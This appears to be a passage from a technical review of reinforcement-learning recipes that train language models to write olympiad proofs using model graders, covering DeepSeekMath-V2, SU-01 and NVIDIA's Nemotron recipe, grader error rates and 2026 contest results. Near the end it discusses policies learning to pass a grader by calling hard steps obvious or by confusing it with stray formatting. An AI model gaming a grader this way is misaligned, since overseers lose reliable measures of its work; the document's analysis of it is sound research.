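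Repeated analysis works well for errors that the grader sometimes detects. If a single analysis has a 20% chance of finding an error, at least one of 16 analyses finds it 97% of the time. More analyses don't help with errors that the grader never detects. The flawed proof then gets the label 1, and the next grader learns to accept similar proofs.

For each contest problem, the final model wrote 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians then marked the top proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO and scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, where the best human score was 90. Shao and colleagues did not report a training run without the reward for self-assessment, so its contribution to these results is unknown.

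### Repairing failed proofs and replaying rare ones

Li and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory and several universities used DeepSeekMath-V2 as the grader for a much smaller model, SU-01, which has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for each token. The training method, published in May 2026, uses several signals in sequence.

The researchers first trained it to imitate 338,000 texts by a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, including solutions, criticisms of solutions and repairs. They then used reinforcement learning, with 128 problems per step and eight rollouts per problem. Before this second stage they removed problems that were too easy or too hard for the policy, and during it they discarded groups of rollouts that all received the same reward.

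The first 96 steps rewarded correct final answers on 8,967 problems. A program compared each answer with the reference as text, then tried to match the two as mathematical expressions. If both checks failed, a language model decided whether the answers were equivalent. This order uses little compute in most cases and still accepts correct answers written in unusual notation.

The last 104 training steps rewarded complete proofs and added 16,287 problems that an answer checker can't handle. DeepSeekMath-V2 now graded the whole solution to every mathematics problem, including those with a checkable answer, as 1 or 0. Without an intermediate grade, a group of nearly complete proofs gets the same rewards as a group of nonsensical ones. Li and colleagues added two other ways to learn from hard problems.

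If fewer than half of the proofs in a group pass, the trainer turns the failures into repair tasks. Each is a new prompt containing the problem, a failed proof, and an instruction to criticise the proof and write a corrected version. Repair tasks make up 20% of the training prompts. Groups in which every proof fails also qualify, since their average reward is 0. A failed proof with the right approach can act as a hint, and the method doesn't need the reference solution that POPE requires. But a proof with a hopeless approach may mislead the policy. The trainer doesn't queue failed repairs for another round, to avoid using updates on problems that are too hard for the policy.

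The trainer also stores rare successes. When exactly one of eight proofs passes, the trainer saves it and later adds it to a group of fresh attempts at the same problem, which guarantees that the group contains a success. If the other seven proofs in the group fail, the stored proof gets an advantage of +0.875 and each failure gets −0.125, because Li and colleagues subtract the mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. Groups with a stored proof make up a quarter of the training that isn't repair. If the store holds several proofs of a problem, the trainer picks the one whose tokens the policy predicts with the most certainty. It retires a problem once half of the fresh attempts succeed.

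Li and colleagues argue that proof grading makes replay safer, because a lone correct answer is often a lucky guess. But replay magnifies the grader's mistakes. When correct proofs are rare, wrong proofs that the grader accepts can outnumber them, as can happen with answer checkers. The trainer would then store mostly wrong proofs and replay each one until the policy could reliably reproduce its error. Removing the hardest problems first reduces this danger, but those are the problems where storing rare successes would help most.

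The table shows how the scores changed from stage to stage, in percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro graded the proofs.

| Stage | AnswerBench | IMO-ProofBench, basic | IMO-ProofBench, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| After imitation | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| After answer rewards | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| After proof rewards | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |
| With repeated checking and repair at test time | – | 91.0 | 49.5 |

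Answer rewards also improved the proofs, by 19 points on the basic half and 10 on the advanced half. The model had already learned by imitation to write rigorous arguments, and getting more answers right probably required more of those arguments to be correct. Proof rewards then helped almost only on the advanced problems, where the score rose by 12.9 points. That is 27 of 210 marks, or about four complete proofs.

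These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the proof grades. The last stage also added 104 steps of training, new problems, repair and replay, and Li and colleagues report no run that continued with answer rewards or left out repair or replay. Their only controlled comparison varied the order of the texts in the imitation stage. In preliminary experiments with different data, starting with the texts that were least predictable for the model gave 55.8% on AnswerBench, compared with 39.5% for a random order and 24.3% for the opposite order.

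At test time, SU-01 can write a proof, criticise it and revise it for up to 30 rounds, accepting a proof only after it passes five checks in a row. With this procedure it scored 35 of 42 points on both the 2025 IMO and the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). That score equals the gold threshold at the IMO and the best score among 340 human competitors at the USAMO. Three olympiad gold medallists marked each proof independently, and the lowest mark counted. Without the extra rounds, SU-01 scored 21 on the IMO and 15 on the USAMO, but a model graded those attempts, so some of the difference may come from the change of grader.

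### Keeping problems that the model sometimes solves

NVIDIA's recipe starts from a much larger model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with 550 billion parameters. To choose problems for reinforcement learning, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, had the model try each problem in a collection four times. They kept the 9,597 problems it solved one, two or three times, as judged by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. During training, they used 16 rollouts per problem and also discarded groups in which every rollout received the same reward. Their proof grading followed the DeepSeekMath-V2 design, but they dropped the reward for self-assessment.

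The filter selects problems on which GRPO has something to compare, and leaves out nearly all those on which success is rare.

| Pass rate | Chance that the filter keeps the problem | Chance that a group of 16 is mixed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 1% | 4% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

The filter removes two thirds of problems with a 10% pass rate, although four in five groups of 16 would have given a signal. The recipe describes only one selection, before training, so it may also exclude problems that the model could solve later as it improves. If the judge accepts 5% of invalid proofs, a problem that the model never solves still has a 19% chance of passing the filter.

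Moshkov and colleagues tracked progress on 133 proof problems from IMO-ProofBench, the 2025 IMO and Putnam, and other 2025 olympiads. GPT-5.5 graded the proofs. They plot the scores and describe a rapid improvement, but do not give numbers for the starting or final scores.

On 30 other problems, 20 of them unpublished, each model wrote, checked and revised its own proofs for up to eight rounds, and a jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 marked the results. The original model scored 162 of 210 points, and the version trained with reinforcement learning scored 180. A third version, trained to imitate proofs and criticisms by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 165. Because each model also checked its own work, these totals don't show how much training improved the proofs before checking.

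Another comparison suggests that the filtered training missed some problems that the imitation-trained version could solve. With 128 first attempts per problem, the best proofs from the reinforcement-learning version earned 135 points. Doubling the attempts raised the score only to 139. Adding 64 attempts by the imitation-trained version instead, which took about the same amount of extra text, raised it from 135 to 159. The imitation-trained version solved some problems that the reinforcement-learning version hardly ever did. This may be because its training texts came from another model and so weren't limited to what Nemotron could already prove.

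### How reliable the grades are

Moshkov and colleagues also tested their models as graders on 300 proofs, using the jury's marks as the standard. A panel accepts a proof only if enough of its independent judgements give full marks.

| Panel | Judgements required | Wrong proofs accepted | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-learning version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
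| Imitation-trained version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |

The researchers chose the strictest panel for their contest system. Accepting a wrong proof ends the search, but rejecting a correct one only causes a delay, because it stays in the pool and can still win at the end. As a training reward, the same panel would reject most of the rare correct proofs. If its error rates applied to a problem with a 5% pass rate, fewer than 1% of the policy's attempts would be correct proofs that earned a reward, and slightly more than half of all accepted proofs would be wrong. With the original model as the grader, about 89% of accepted proofs would be wrong. The 300 proofs include an unusually large share of difficult cases, so a grader would probably do better on ordinary rollouts.

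Adding judgements doesn't remove errors that all the graders share. The strictest panel accepted 25 proofs, and the jury gave 23 of them full marks. Of the other two, one lost a point for a formality, and the other got 0 because it relied on the false assumption that the columns of a grid could be swapped. A counterexample refutes its conclusion, but the three Nemotron models had given that proof full marks in all 24 of their judgements. SU-01 made the same kind of mistake on Problem 6 of the 2025 IMO, and the human markers gave its solution 0.

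The jury also consists of models, but the 2026 IMO allowed a comparison with human grading. NVIDIA's system took part officially and scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold threshold. Its own graders and the jury had both estimated about 32. The official markers gave full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The model grades differed only on those two problems, where they totaled roughly four points instead of two. In this one contest, which is a small sample, the models agreed with the human markers on the problems the system had solved but were too generous on the ones it hadn't, which matter most when successes are rare.

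Some published comparisons score models with a grader that was used to train one of them. Shao and colleagues report that DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 problems from their own collection, but the final version of the grader that had supplied DeepSeekMath-V2's rewards marked the proofs. The other two models had not been trained against that grader. The contest results are much stronger evidence because mathematicians marked them.

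To test automatic graders, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues collected 435 model-written solutions to 145 competition problems and had experts mark them from 0 to 7. They gave the experts a marking scheme for each problem because even experts' partial credit is otherwise subjective and inconsistent. The essay *The Inferences We Make Along the Way* suggests using such schemes for training rewards. For example, on a 2025 USAMO problem about a polynomial of degree n, a solution could earn a point for showing that it is enough to consider n = k + 1. A grader can check for a specific step more easily than it can judge a whole proof, and the points could also be used to rank failed proofs. But somebody has to solve each problem and write the scheme first.

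The essay, which discusses models from 2025, also predicts that policies will learn to get difficult steps past a proof grader by calling them obvious. Later recipes show that training with a proof grader can succeed, but they guard against exploitation. Before grading, Li and colleagues substitute a standard fallback answer for any response that contains stray formatting markers or severe repetition. This prevents the policy from earning a reward by confusing the grader, but it doesn't catch a fluent argument with a missing step.

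Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that anyone who can formalise a proof doesn't need a grader, because Lean can check it. A judge then only has to decide whether the formal theorem is the intended one. For a policy that writes in ordinary language, this moves the difficulty to translation, because a correct proof that the translator can't formalise would look like a failure.

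### What companies disclose about their 2026 results

Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026) reports that two systems, Huawei's Celia and Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0, got perfect scores at the 2026 IMO under official marking. It also reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Axiom Math and Moonshot AI scored 42 of 42 in a separate test, which an investor organised and Claude-based agents marked. NVIDIA's experience is a reason not to treat the agent-marked scores as equivalent to official ones.

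Huawei and Xiaohongshu had not published enough technical detail for outsiders to compare model sizes, computing resources or numbers of attempts, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026). Outsiders also can't infer from the scores what rewards the companies used, because a perfect score could come from training on graded proofs, from formal checking, or from a long search with a model trained mostly on final answers.

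Publishing the proofs at least lets other people check the results. For a test called First Proof, eleven researchers chose ten lemmas from their own unreleased papers and gave AI companies and anyone else a week to prove them. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that groups from OpenAI and Google posted their models' responses to all ten, and that five of OpenAI's proofs appeared to be correct.
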